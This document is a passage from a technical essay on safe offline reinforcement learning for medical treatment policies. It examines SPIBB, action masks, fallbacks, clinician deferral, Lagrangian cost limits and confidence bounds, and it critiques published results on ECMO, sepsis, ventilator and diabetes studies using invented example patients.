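SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities, which no hospital has written down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them with how often each treatment was chosen in each state in the data, and prove a looser guarantee. For a state that never appears in the data, they give every treatment the same probability. In a clinic, one in five patients of a kind nobody has treated before would get metformin. Under the rules of case two, masking those equal probabilities leaves insulin with a probability of 100%. A patient with no similar patients on record would therefore get a recommendation, even though the invented patient, who has 200, would get none.

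The guarantee in these results covers expected return, not compliance with rules. Copying clinicians compensates for missing data, but a designer still has to impose the safety rules separately. In case two, restricting the baseline to the allowed set gives 0/0 because clinicians never gave insulin to such patients, so there is nothing to copy.

### A test on children receiving heart-lung support

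In the workshop paper *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) applied SPIBB to a very small dataset. It contains just over 6,000 hours of records from 78 children with a mean age of 4.66 years. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of the heart or lungs by adding oxygen to blood outside the body.

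Every hour, the policy decides whether to raise, lower or keep each of four settings: the circuit's blood flow, oxygen flow and oxygen concentration, and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward combines hourly changes in measurements such as blood pressure and lactate with a score for brain injury. A first abnormal brain score subtracts 5 points, recovery adds 5, and continuing injury subtracts between 5 and 10.

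The FQI-SC algorithm adds the SPIBB restriction to fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that repeatedly fits regression models to Bellman targets. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues grouped the training hours into 100 clusters of similar states. A treatment has support if clinicians chose it at least 5, 10 or 15 times in the patient's cluster, depending on the version of the algorithm. If no treatment has support, the algorithm uses the clinicians' observed treatment probabilities, both to recommend a treatment and to calculate the Bellman target.

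They trained on two-thirds of the children and tested on the rest, rotating the groups three times. "Disagreement" is the share of hours when the policy's most likely option differed from what the clinicians did. The balance score is the harmonic mean of estimated value and agreement, after rescaling both from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration, no restriction | −0.18 ± 0.28 | 68% | 0.47 |
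| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 ± 0.56 | 6% | 0.50 |
| FQI-SC, threshold 5 | −3.04 ± 0.20 | 20% | 0.65 |
| FQI-SC, threshold 10 | −3.56 ± 0.13 | 11% | 0.63 |
| FQI-SC, threshold 15 | −3.56 ± 0.14 | 9% | 0.63 |

Raising the threshold brings the policy closer to clinicians' choices, as intended. At a threshold of 5, disagreement with clinicians is 71% lower than without the restriction, and the estimated value is 1.28 points higher than for imitation. These results don't show whether any child would do better, because all the values are estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. The unrestricted policy has by far the highest estimated value, but its choices also have the least data behind them.

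The comparison with imitation also doesn't measure FQI-SC's gain over its own baseline, the observed shares it falls back on in each cluster. The imitation policy is a separate neural network, and the results include no estimated value for the observed shares. That value may be close to −3.56, where the two stricter versions ended up, in which case the gain over the baseline would be about 0.5 rather than 1.28.

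A threshold of 5 can be met with little independent evidence. The training data contain about 42 hours per cluster, and consecutive hours of one child's treatment are likely to fall in the same cluster, so all five records could come from a single morning. The program also counts support for each setting separately, although the four settings have 81 joint combinations. Clinicians may often have raised the blood flow and often lowered the oxygen flow without ever doing both together.

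The explicit fallback was probably rarely used. With three options, any cluster with 13 hours of data must have at least five records for one of them. Clinicians mostly left settings alone, so "keep" will often reach five records well before that. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues don't say how many decisions used the fallback, and it remains largely untested.

The length of each child's record may also introduce bias. The study kept the first 48 hours of data for children whose brain scores stayed normal, but everything up to the last brain assessment for those with lasting or worsening injury. The later hours therefore come disproportionately from injured children, and a Q-function could learn to associate the states typical of those hours with harm that the treatment didn't cause.

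The sample is also much too small for the theory. Simão and colleagues' bound has an extra term for estimating the baseline. With 100 clusters, three options and 78 patients, that term alone is 2.4 times the largest possible difference between two policies, and reducing it to that difference would take about 456 patients. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, while this study fits its Q-function to continuous measurements. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues list the small cohort, unmeasured confounding and the lack of prospective outcomes among their study's limitations, and say the work isn't meant for clinical deployment.

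The study imposed no safety rules, but anyone adding them would need to account for how the program avoids probabilities of exactly zero, which is by adding 0.001 to every count. For the invented patient, this would give insulin a baseline probability of about 5 in a million. In case two, masking would then make the policy certain to recommend insulin, just as it did when the probability was one in a million.

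### Holding the treatment or following a protocol

Holding the current treatment is simple and easy to explain, and for a stable outpatient it may be harmless for a week or two. But it is appropriate only if the current treatment is still acceptable, and metformin no longer is for a patient whose eGFR has just fallen to 25. A doctor may also read "no change" as advice when the program has found no allowed treatment, so the screen should show which of the two applies.

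A fixed protocol is a treatment or sequence of treatments that clinicians have agreed on in advance and can review line by line. But it takes few details about the patient into account, and it may include treatments that the rules bar, so the program has to check the protocol's output against the rules too.

Regulated devices already use similar fallbacks. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes non-binding recommendations on the design, testing and labelling of devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. According to a summary by RegDesk, a regulatory information service, the guidance defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation.

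The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, has a fallback for missing sensor data. In automated mode, an algorithm sets the insulin dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If no data arrive for 20 minutes, the pump switches to a limited mode, according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics, a medical software company. It then delivers no more than the person's preprogrammed background insulin until a valid reading arrives, when it returns to full automation. The user can also turn the algorithm off, according to a later clearance letter (FDA, 2025).

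Holding the last dose would be more dangerous here. If the algorithm had just raised insulin because of a meal and the sensor then failed, the pump would continue at the higher rate while glucose fell undetected. The preset rate limits that risk, but it doesn't protect someone whose glucose is rising, because the pump won't give extra insulin until the sensor recovers. MobiHealthNews quotes an FDA warning that lost communication between devices can lead to glucose that is too low or too high.

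FDA's rules for this class of controller require manufacturers to show that therapy stays safe both when communication fails and when it resumes, according to the text reproduced by Innolitics. A designer of a treatment policy could follow this approach by specifying what triggers the fallback, the limits on what it may do, and what ends it.

The analogy is imperfect because a sensor fault usually ends within hours, whereas a new reading doesn't resolve a conflict between rules. Each user also has a background rate chosen for them, but a policy for starting new drugs may have no default that is acceptable for everyone.

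### Relaxing rules in order of priority

If the rules contradict each other, the designer can rank them and have the program drop them, starting with the least important, until a treatment becomes available. The ranking can matter a lot, as in case two, where insulin is allowed but has no records. Suppose the program therefore relaxes one rule to reach a treatment that the learned policy sometimes gives.

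| Rule relaxed | Treatments now allowed | Learned policy after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Intensify while blood sugar is high | A, E | No change 100% |
| Intolerance to DPP-4 inhibitors | D, E | DPP-4 inhibitor 100% |
| Kidney rules | B, C, E | Metformin 62.5%, SGLT2 inhibitor 37.5% |

Relaxing the rule that treatment must be intensified seems the least dangerous, because that rule expresses a goal of treatment, while the others protect the patient from a particular drug. But severity also matters. "Intolerance" can mean mild nausea or a serious allergic reaction, and a single fixed ranking of rules treats them the same. Clinicians should mark some rules as never to be relaxed, and if those rules alone exclude every treatment, the program should stop and leave the decision to a clinician.

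If breaking a kidney rule adds 10 penalty points and breaking any lesser rule adds 4, a program that minimizes the total will break one kidney rule rather than three lesser ones. Under a strict order of priority, the program would break any number of lesser rules before it broke a kidney rule.

There is also probably no reason to relax a rule in case two. The rules there don't conflict, insulin may be the right drug, and a lack of data about an allowed treatment is a poor reason to use a barred one. Relaxing a rule would only move the patient to a treatment with more records, which in the first row means leaving high blood sugar untreated.

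### Handing the decision to a clinician

A clinician can use information that the records lack, such as what the patient says in conversation or the result of a new test. Zhao argues that uncertainty should determine what a system does, including whether it recommends, defers or collects more information, and that a policy that abstains appropriately can be worth more than one that always acts.

Deferring has costs, though, and one can compare it with the treatments by giving it a Q-value of its own:

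$$Q(s,\text{defer})=-c+\mathbb{E}\big[V^{H}(s_\Delta)\big]$$

Here c is the penalty for using the clinician's time, s_Δ is the patient's state after the delay, and V^H is the expected return once the clinician decides. Suppose the clinician's decision is worth 0.60 for the invented patient, and time and delay together reduce that by 0.03. Deferring is then worth 0.57, slightly better than adding the DPP-4 inhibitor at 0.55. If the reduction were 0.10, adding the DPP-4 inhibitor would be better, although its Q-value is based on six records and may be unreliable.

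The formula also shows that deferral is incomplete as a fallback, because the patient's state changes during the delay and some default has to apply in the meantime. For an outpatient, that could mean staying on the same tablets for a few more days. A ventilator has to keep delivering breaths, so its designer needs a protocol or a safe setting for the interval, and an alarm that calls somebody else if the first person doesn't respond.

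Frequent requests also make each one less useful, because people pay less attention to alerts as they multiply (alert fatigue). Catching more cases can therefore produce a worse result. In an invented example, a clinic has 400 visits a day, six of which need careful review. A strict threshold flags eight visits, including four of the six, and the doctor reviews 95% of flagged visits properly, so on average 3.8 of the six get a good review. A looser threshold flags 80 visits, including all six, but the doctor has so many to read that she reviews only 60% properly, and the average falls to 3.6. At five minutes per visit, the looser threshold also takes nearly seven hours of review instead of 40 minutes.

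What patients receive is the outcome of a joint policy. If the system defers with probability d(s) and the clinician otherwise accepts its advice, this policy is

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a|s)=(1-d(s))\,\pi_{\mathcal{A}}(a|s)+d(s)\,\pi_H(a|s)$$

where π_H describes what clinicians do when the system asks them. One can't simply substitute the behaviour policy for π_H. Past clinicians chose without an alert, at the normal time and for the full range of patients, while the system would send them mainly the difficult ones. Records made before the system existed contain no examples of π_H, so off-policy evaluation has to assume what it would be.

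Clinicians will sometimes change, delay or ignore the advice in the remaining cases too, and some will accept it without checking, which is known as automation bias. Zhao therefore recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and when they override it. Merely prompting a doctor to confirm basal insulin encourages her to agree without checking. It would be better to tell her that the rules leave only insulin and that none of 200 similar patients received it.

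### Offering several treatments

Set-valued policies involve the clinician in every decision, not only when the system fails. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) trained a policy that returns a set of treatments with nearly equal value and lets the clinician choose. The clinician can then consider side effects, cost or the patient's preferences, which the reward leaves out.

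An obvious way to build the set is to include every treatment whose optimal Q-value is within, say, 5% of the best. But that Q-value assumes perfect choices at every later visit. If all the reward comes at the end and the clinician picks the worst treatment in the set each time, the value falls by 5% at each visit. After 18 visits, only 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, is left. Tang and colleagues instead calculate Q-values on the assumption that every later choice is the worst one in its set:

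$$\pi(s)=\{a: Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)V^{*}(s)\},\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The total loss then stays within the chosen margin ζ, whatever the clinician picks. Such a policy provably exists if rewards are never negative and a patient can never return to an earlier state. Patients do return to earlier states, but adding the visit number to the state makes the state at each visit distinct.

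The experiment used data from 20,940 people with sepsis, with 750 groups of similar states and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one option. The policy's estimated value was 3% or 8% below that of the best single-choice policy, depending on the evaluation method. The proof doesn't cover this experiment because the reward for death was −100.

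Before training, Tang and colleagues removed every treatment with fewer than five records in a state, and if none was left, they used the most frequent one. This keeps the set from being empty but doesn't account for safety rules, so the fallback treatment may be barred. In case one, applying the kidney rules and the five-record minimum leaves "no change" at 0.40 and the DPP-4 inhibitor at 0.55. If this is treated as a single decision, the doctor would see only the DPP-4 inhibitor with a 5% margin. She wouldn't see insulin, even though she may know from trials or experience that it suits patients with weak kidneys. A designer could list insulin separately, marked as having no records.

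In the sepsis data, sicker patients had fewer near-equivalent options on average, so clinicians would have the least choice for the patients who are hardest to treat. But the policy sometimes rated very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors as equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients in these cases may be so ill that either choice leads to a similar outcome. Confounding could produce the same pattern, since the sickest patients get the highest doses. A doctor who sees both "maximum dose" and "no treatment" on a list cannot tell which explanation applies to her patient.

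## What can be guaranteed: each decision, average harm, and confidence from limited data

Masking keeps barred treatments out of every recommendation, however badly the policy has learned. This protects the patient only if the rules cover the danger, the inputs are correct and current, at least one treatment is allowed, and the patient gets the treatment that the system recommended.

### The premises behind a mask

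A mask enforces only the rules that someone has written down. The Singapore rules, for example, don't cover metformin that a patient already takes, and a dose rule can miss a bin that contains both permitted and forbidden doses.

Bad inputs are harder to notice. Suppose a patient's latest eGFR on file is 32, measured eleven months ago. If it has since fallen 4 points to 28, the mask wrongly allows metformin even though the software works correctly. A clinic can treat old results as missing, or bar the drug below 35 when the result is old. Either choice withholds metformin from some people who could safely take it.

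Software often fills in missing measurements with estimates, which can keep a rule from applying when it should. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) presents a network that summarizes the condition of patients with sepsis. When a measurement is missing, the network combines the patient's last value with the average for all patients, giving the average more weight as time passes. This may well help with prediction, but suppose a kidney rule used such an estimate for a patient whose last eGFR was 25, where the average is 75. Once the average had a weight of 20%, the estimate would be 35, and the ban on metformin would lapse because nobody had repeated the test. The mask should therefore use the original result and its date.

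Averaging over time causes a similar problem. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When they averaged glucose over windows of one to four hours, many episodes of low and high glucose disappeared from the data. For example, readings of 3.2 and 7.0 mmol/L average 5.1, so a rule that stops insulin below 3.9 wouldn't apply.

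Tests before installation can catch cases where no treatment is allowed, but treatment delivery is harder to check. Zhao points out that a record may show what a doctor ordered rather than what the patient received. A mask also checks a treatment only once, when the policy chooses it, so an insulin rate that was acceptable at a glucose of 6 keeps running if glucose falls to 3.5 before the next decision.

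If each premise fails at some rate per decision, the chance that a patient gets a treatment the rules should have barred is at most the sum of those rates, whether or not the failures are independent:

$$P(\text{harmful treatment given})\le p_{\text{rules}}+p_{\text{inputs}}+p_{\text{empty}}+p_{\text{delivery}}$$

With hypothetical rates of 0.2%, 1%, 0 and 0.5%, the limit is 1.7%. Training a better policy doesn't lower any of these rates, so a clinic that wants a stronger guarantee should start with its laboratory data.

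### Obeying the rules and helping the patient

A policy that never changes a prescription obeys all four Singapore rules for every patient, but it would leave high blood sugar untreated for years.

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a less artificial example. It builds simulated patients from 2,428 real cases that two senior physicians had checked, and tests 16 language models as general practitioners on 485 of those cases. A model can question or examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. A mask enforces the sequence of work, so no model can treat a patient before making a diagnosis.

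The mask worked as intended, but the models still made dangerous choices. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, yet it failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. A model could avoid this error entirely by referring everyone. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer referrals, 40.3%, but failed to manage 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated.

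A mask can't directly ban missed referrals, because which patients needed a specialist becomes clear only afterwards or from an expert's review. Chen and colleagues therefore count missed referrals as a harm and try to limit how often they happen on average.

### Training with a price on harm

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a cost limit. The aim is to find a policy π that maximizes the expected total reward J_r(π) while keeping the expected total cost J_c(π) at or below the limit ξ.

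Lagrangian training turns the limit into a price. It combines reward and cost in one formula, with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\xi\big)$$

The program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price and then adjusts the price according to the estimated cost Ĵ_c:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-\xi)\big)$$

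Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, unlike a fixed penalty, which the designer has to guess.

The penalty can be added in several places. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the reward, replacing r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)ξ). The constant (1 − γ)ξ adds up to ξ after discounting, so maximizing the new reward maximizes L, and any offline algorithm can do this. A designer can instead train one Q-function for reward and another for cost, and rank treatments by Q_r − λQ_c. A third option is to leave the reward and the Q-functions unchanged and add the penalty to the loss that trains the policy's probabilities.

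The invented patient shows how this can go wrong. Suppose many patients are identical to her, each faces a single decision, any barred treatment has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.05. In case one, metformin is barred and has a Q-value of 0.70, while insulin, the allowed treatment with the highest Q-value, has 0.60. A greedy policy picks metformin when λ is below 0.10 and insulin when λ is above it.

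Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.05. The policy picks metformin for the first three updates, each of which adds 0.0475 to λ, bringing it to 0.1425. The policy then picks insulin, and λ falls by 0.0025 per update until it drops below 0.10. At that point the policy picks metformin for one update, and the cycle repeats. The policy therefore picks metformin in one of every 20 updates in the repeating cycle, which is exactly the 5% limit. But if a designer stops training and installs the current policy, it will give every patient insulin or every patient metformin, depending on when training stopped.

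Chemingui and colleagues report that, in practice, Lagrangian methods oscillate, diverge or settle on policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. They also prove that their own method converges, but the proof covers the average of all the policies produced in training, while the program in their experiments keeps only the last one.

Capping the multiplier λ too low can also keep the policy from meeting the cost limit. With λ capped at 0.08, the policy in the example picks metformin for everyone, however long training lasts. The cap has to be at least 0.10 here, although Chemingui and colleagues argue that any bounded range of multipliers is enough.

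If ξ is 0, the update can never lower λ, because an expected cost can't be less than 0. λ then keeps rising as long as the policy gives any probability to a barred treatment. Where a rule applies to single decisions and the program can check it, a mask sets that probability to 0 without using λ.

### Fewer guideline violations in sepsis

Liang and colleagues tried Lagrangian training on 15,415 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis. Their policy chooses one of nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours for up to 72 hours, or at most 18 decisions. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death. A treatment counts as one violation if it breaks rules drawn from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, for example by giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluids. The limit was an average of 0.10 violations per decision, and they added the penalty to the training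 loss of implicit Q-learning.

They trained policies on measurements alone and on measurements combined with clinical notes. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Policy | Cost limit | Estimated value | Decisions that break a guideline | Patients affected over 18 decisions, if violations are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | none | 0.528 | 7.9% | 77% |
| Measurements only | none | 0.591 | 18.2% | 97% |
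| Measurements only | 0.10 | 0.582 | 7.8% | 77% |
| Measurements and notes | none | 0.679 | 13.1% | 92% |
| Measurements and notes | 0.10 | 0.662 | 5.3% | 62% |

The cost limit cut violations by more than half in both versions, while estimated value fell by 0.009 in one and 0.017 in the other. These losses may be too small to measure. A policy trained on measurements alone scores 0.574 in the paper's main results and 0.591 in this comparison, so estimates for much the same policy can differ by 0.017.

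The estimates also have a larger problem. Since 13.2% of the stays ended in death, the average recorded reward should be at least 0.60 even after discounting, yet fitted Q-evaluation estimates 0.528 for the clinicians. This error of 0.07 is about half the best policy's apparent gain over the clinicians.

Violations didn't reach zero because the limit allowed 10% and the policy samples treatments from a softmax, which gives every option some probability. An exact solution would sit at the limit, since the policies exceeded it without the constraint. Rates of 7.8% and 5.3% suggest that training stopped before reaching the exact solution, leaving violations below the limit.

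Nobody gave these treatments to patients, so the percentages presumably describe what each policy would recommend in situations that the clinicians' care had produced. A policy that withheld fluids early and gave vasopressors later could therefore appear to follow a fluids-first rule, because the recorded patients had already received fluids from their doctors.

### From decisions to patients

A low rate per decision can affect many patients. If each of n decisions breaks a rule with probability p, and violations are independent, the share of patients with at least one violation is

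$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each decision independently has a 1% chance of violating a limit, then over 18 decisions 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or 16.5%, of patients would have at least one violation. To keep that share at 1%, the rate per decision would have to be about 0.056%, or one in 1,800.

Violations are unlikely to be independent, because the same patient keeps triggering the same rule. At a violation rate of 1%, the share of patients affected could be as low as 1%, if the same few patients got a barred treatment every time, or as high as 18%, if no patient had more than one. The average number of violations is the same in all these cases. The sepsis study's 10% limit permits an average of 1.8 violations per patient, so a policy could comply while breaking a guideline at least once for every patient.

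### Lagrangian training of a language model

Chen and colleagues used the same approach to train a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They compared group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each case and reinforces the better ones, with a constrained version that adds multipliers for safety failures and test costs.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Needed referrals missed | Local management missed |
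|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The test set has 201 patients who needed a referral. The constrained version missed about 165 of them and ordinary GRPO about 168, a difference that could easily be chance. Both versions also failed more often than the original model to manage patients who didn't need a specialist.

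Chen and colleagues say the method gives no formal safety guarantee, because it optimizes a penalized objective and doesn't enforce the limits exactly. They also capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. A cap can leave a policy above its limit, but it isn't clear whether this one affected the result.

### Putting a confidence level on average harm

Lagrangian training aims at a limit without showing that the finished policy meets it. Seldonian algorithms add such a test. The designer chooses a measure of harm, a limit and an acceptable error rate δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

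$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi)\le\xi\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The usual design splits the data in two. The program uses the first part to find a promising policy and the second to calculate an upper bound on that policy's average harm. If the bound is above the limit, the program returns no policy, so the system as a whole also needs a fallback.

The probability is over possible datasets, not over patients. If many hospitals each ran the procedure on fresh data with δ set to 0.05, at most 5% would end up with a policy over the limit. A policy within the limit can still harm individual patients.

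Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. If each patient's cost lies between 0 and 1, patients are independent, and n patients have an average cost of ĉ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is at most

$$\hat c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose clinicians give a policy's treatments to 500 patients and observe an average harm of 0.05. The 95% upper confidence bound adds √(2.996/1000), or 0.055, to this average, giving 0.105. With 2,000 patients and the same average, it adds only 0.027, giving 0.077. If the limit is 0.10, the policy fails the test with 500 patients and passes with 2,000.

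If the cost is always 0 or 1, an exact binomial bound is tighter, at about 0.07 and 0.06. Here n has to be the number of patients rather than visits, because visits by the same patient resemble each other. Treating 18 visits from each of 500 patients as 9,000 independent observations would give a bound of 0.063, which is too low.

The designer must also choose the policy before the test. If a designer tests 20 policies on the same 500 patients and keeps whichever passes, one of them can easily pass by luck. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and raises the bound from 0.105 to 0.127.

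Confidence bounds are a poor way to show that a policy obeys a ban. If no violations occur among 500 patients, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a violation. A mask avoids this problem because its guarantee comes from how the program works, so the premises of that guarantee need testing instead.

A related method, batch policy learning under constraints (Le and colleagues, 2019), uses past records directly, combining offline reinforcement learning with updates to the multiplier. According to Chemingui and colleagues, it must estimate policies' values from past data several times per iteration, which is slow and lets errors build up.

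Multi-objective SPIBB extends the method of copying clinicians where data are scarce. It aims to ensure, with high probability, that the new policy does at least as well as the existing one on every objective, including each cost. Because this guarantee is relative to the existing policy, applying it to the sepsis guidelines would allow violations at the clinicians' rate of 7.9%.

### Why past records give weaker guarantees

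The Hoeffding calculation assumes that patients received the new policy's treatments. In past records, clinicians chose treatments under their own policy, so each patient's cost has to be reweighted, which can make it far greater than 1.

In case one, the masked stochastic policy gives the DPP-4 inhibitor with probability 0.25, while clinicians gave it to 3% of similar patients. Each record in which they gave it therefore gets a weight of 0.25/0.03, or about 8.3. A cost of 1 then counts as 8.3, which widens the margin in Hoeffding's bound by the same factor, from 0.055 to 0.456 with 500 records. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, reducing it to 0.055 would take 69 times as many, or about 35,000.

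That is for one decision, and weights multiply over a course of treatment. Even if no weight exceeded 1.2 at any visit, the largest possible weight after 18 visits would be 1.2¹⁸, or about 27. Achieving the margin would then require about 350,000 patients. Bounds that account for how much the weights vary can require fewer patients, but they can't supply outcomes for treatments clinicians never gave.

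Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. The estimate is also biased in small samples, although Liang and colleagues describe it as unbiased. In either version, the designer usually has to estimate the clinicians' probabilities too, and the bound doesn't account for errors in those probabilities.

A narrow interval can also be misleading. Liang and colleagues resampled their data to get a 95% interval of 0.673 to 0.686 for their best unconstrained policy. This interval reflects how much the estimate varies with the sample of patients, but not errors in the fitted Q-function, such as the apparent error of 0.07 for clinicians.

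Hidden confounding is worse, because collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Suppose half of all patients are frail, and doctors can see this but it isn't in the records. A drug harms 2% of robust patients and 12% of frail ones. Doctors mostly avoid giving it to frail patients, so only 10% of the patients who get it are frail. The records therefore show harm in 3% of treated patients. A policy that doesn't have frailty as an input and gives the drug to everyone would harm 7%.

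| Recorded patients who got the drug | Upper bound from the records | True harm under the policy | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.085 | 0.07 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.057 | 0.07 | No |
| 20,000 | 0.039 | 0.07 | No |

With a limit of 0.06, the drug would fail the test with 500 patients and pass with 2,000, so the larger dataset leads to the wrong decision. The bound on harm is correct for the patients doctors chose to treat, but the policy would treat a different group.

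Zhao recommends varying the assumptions about unmeasured confounding and reporting the range over which a policy stays acceptable. Here, an analyst could calculate that the harm would exceed 6% if more than 40% of new patients were frail, since 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. A clinic could then check a sample of its patients for frailty, which is much cheaper than a trial.

### Testing policies on simulated patients

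In a simulator, researchers can measure a policy's average harm directly, without importance weights. They can simulate as many patients as they like, so statistical uncertainty nearly disappears. The remaining uncertainty is how closely the simulator resembles real patients.

Methods for offline reinforcement learning under a cost limit have mostly been compared on simulated robots. Chemingui and colleagues used eight tasks in which simulated robots run between boundaries or move in a circle, with a strict limit on total cost. Their method treats choosing the multiplier λ as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with uncertain outcomes. It tries five values and learns which to use, so it doesn't have to estimate each policy's cost from past data.

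Of the nine methods compared, only the paper's own method kept average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. Two others did so on six. A Lagrangian version of an established offline method exceeded the limit on seven tasks, with average costs 7 to 30 times the limit. Imitating only the recorded runs that stayed within the limit also failed on seven tasks, so a designer can't assume that copying compliant records produces a compliant policy.

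Even the successful method was unreliable on one task, flying a drone between boundaries. Its cost there averaged 0.68 of the limit over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, the only three values that fit these figures are 0, 0 and about 2.04. So one of the three policies had about twice the allowed cost, even though the average was within the limit. A clinic would use only one policy, so a safe average over three would not protect its patients.

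In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ventilator policies on 98 digital twins, simulated patients whose lungs and circulation follow physiological equations. They trained the policies on records of 11,585 American patients and calibrated the twins to patients in Aachen, Germany. The safety limits were a minimum level of oxygen in the blood, a maximum level of carbon dioxide, and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH₂O.

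T-CQL is a version of conservative Q-learning that uses the patient's recent history and penalizes treatments not recorded in the data more heavily when the network's estimates seem uncertain.

| Policy | Estimated value from past records | All safety limits met in the twins |
|---|---|---|
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
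| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |

Yu and colleagues call their approach "safety-guaranteed", but it missed at least one limit more than half the time. The rates for T-CQL and the clinicians match 47 and 43 of the 98 twins, so T-CQL's advantage may amount to four simulated patients. More importantly, conservative Q-learning scored far above clinicians on past records but clearly below them in the twins.

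A mask could have enforced the pressure limit, because with this type of ventilation peak pressure is roughly the sum of two settings that the policy chooses. The mask would exclude every combination that adds up to more than 35. No filter on the settings can guarantee oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, which depend on how the patient responds. A designer could therefore mask for pressure and use a cost limit for the blood gases.

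Frost and colleagues investigated why estimates from past records can be so wrong. Hospital staff act at irregular times, but researchers usually sort the records into equal time intervals before training. If a nurse sees high glucose at 10:05 and raises the insulin at 10:20, both events fall into the same interval. One common method then pairs the insulin change with glucose from the previous interval, so the high reading seems to follow the treatment it prompted. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs in the intensive-care records.

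Frost and colleagues measured the consequences in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A competent but imperfect policy produced 10 million steps of data, with 10 minutes to two hours between decisions. They then trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions with regular intervals, repeating each experiment 50 times.

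On the original data, conservative and implicit Q-learning both did substantially better than the behavior policy, which had produced the data. With four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the behavior policy, and up to 60% worse than they had with the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate on the original data, but on the two-hour and four-hour data it still predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the behavior policy's.

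The dataset was very large by medical standards, so sampling error can't explain the failure, and a confidence bound calculated from the same regular intervals would not have detected it. The effect could be smaller in a hospital, because the simulated decisions came at random times, while real staff tend to act sooner when a patient gets worse. But four-hour intervals are standard in sepsis research, and the study with the 5.3% violation rate used them.

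Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their policies in a prospective trial with patients and two used a simulator. The other 45 relied entirely on past records.
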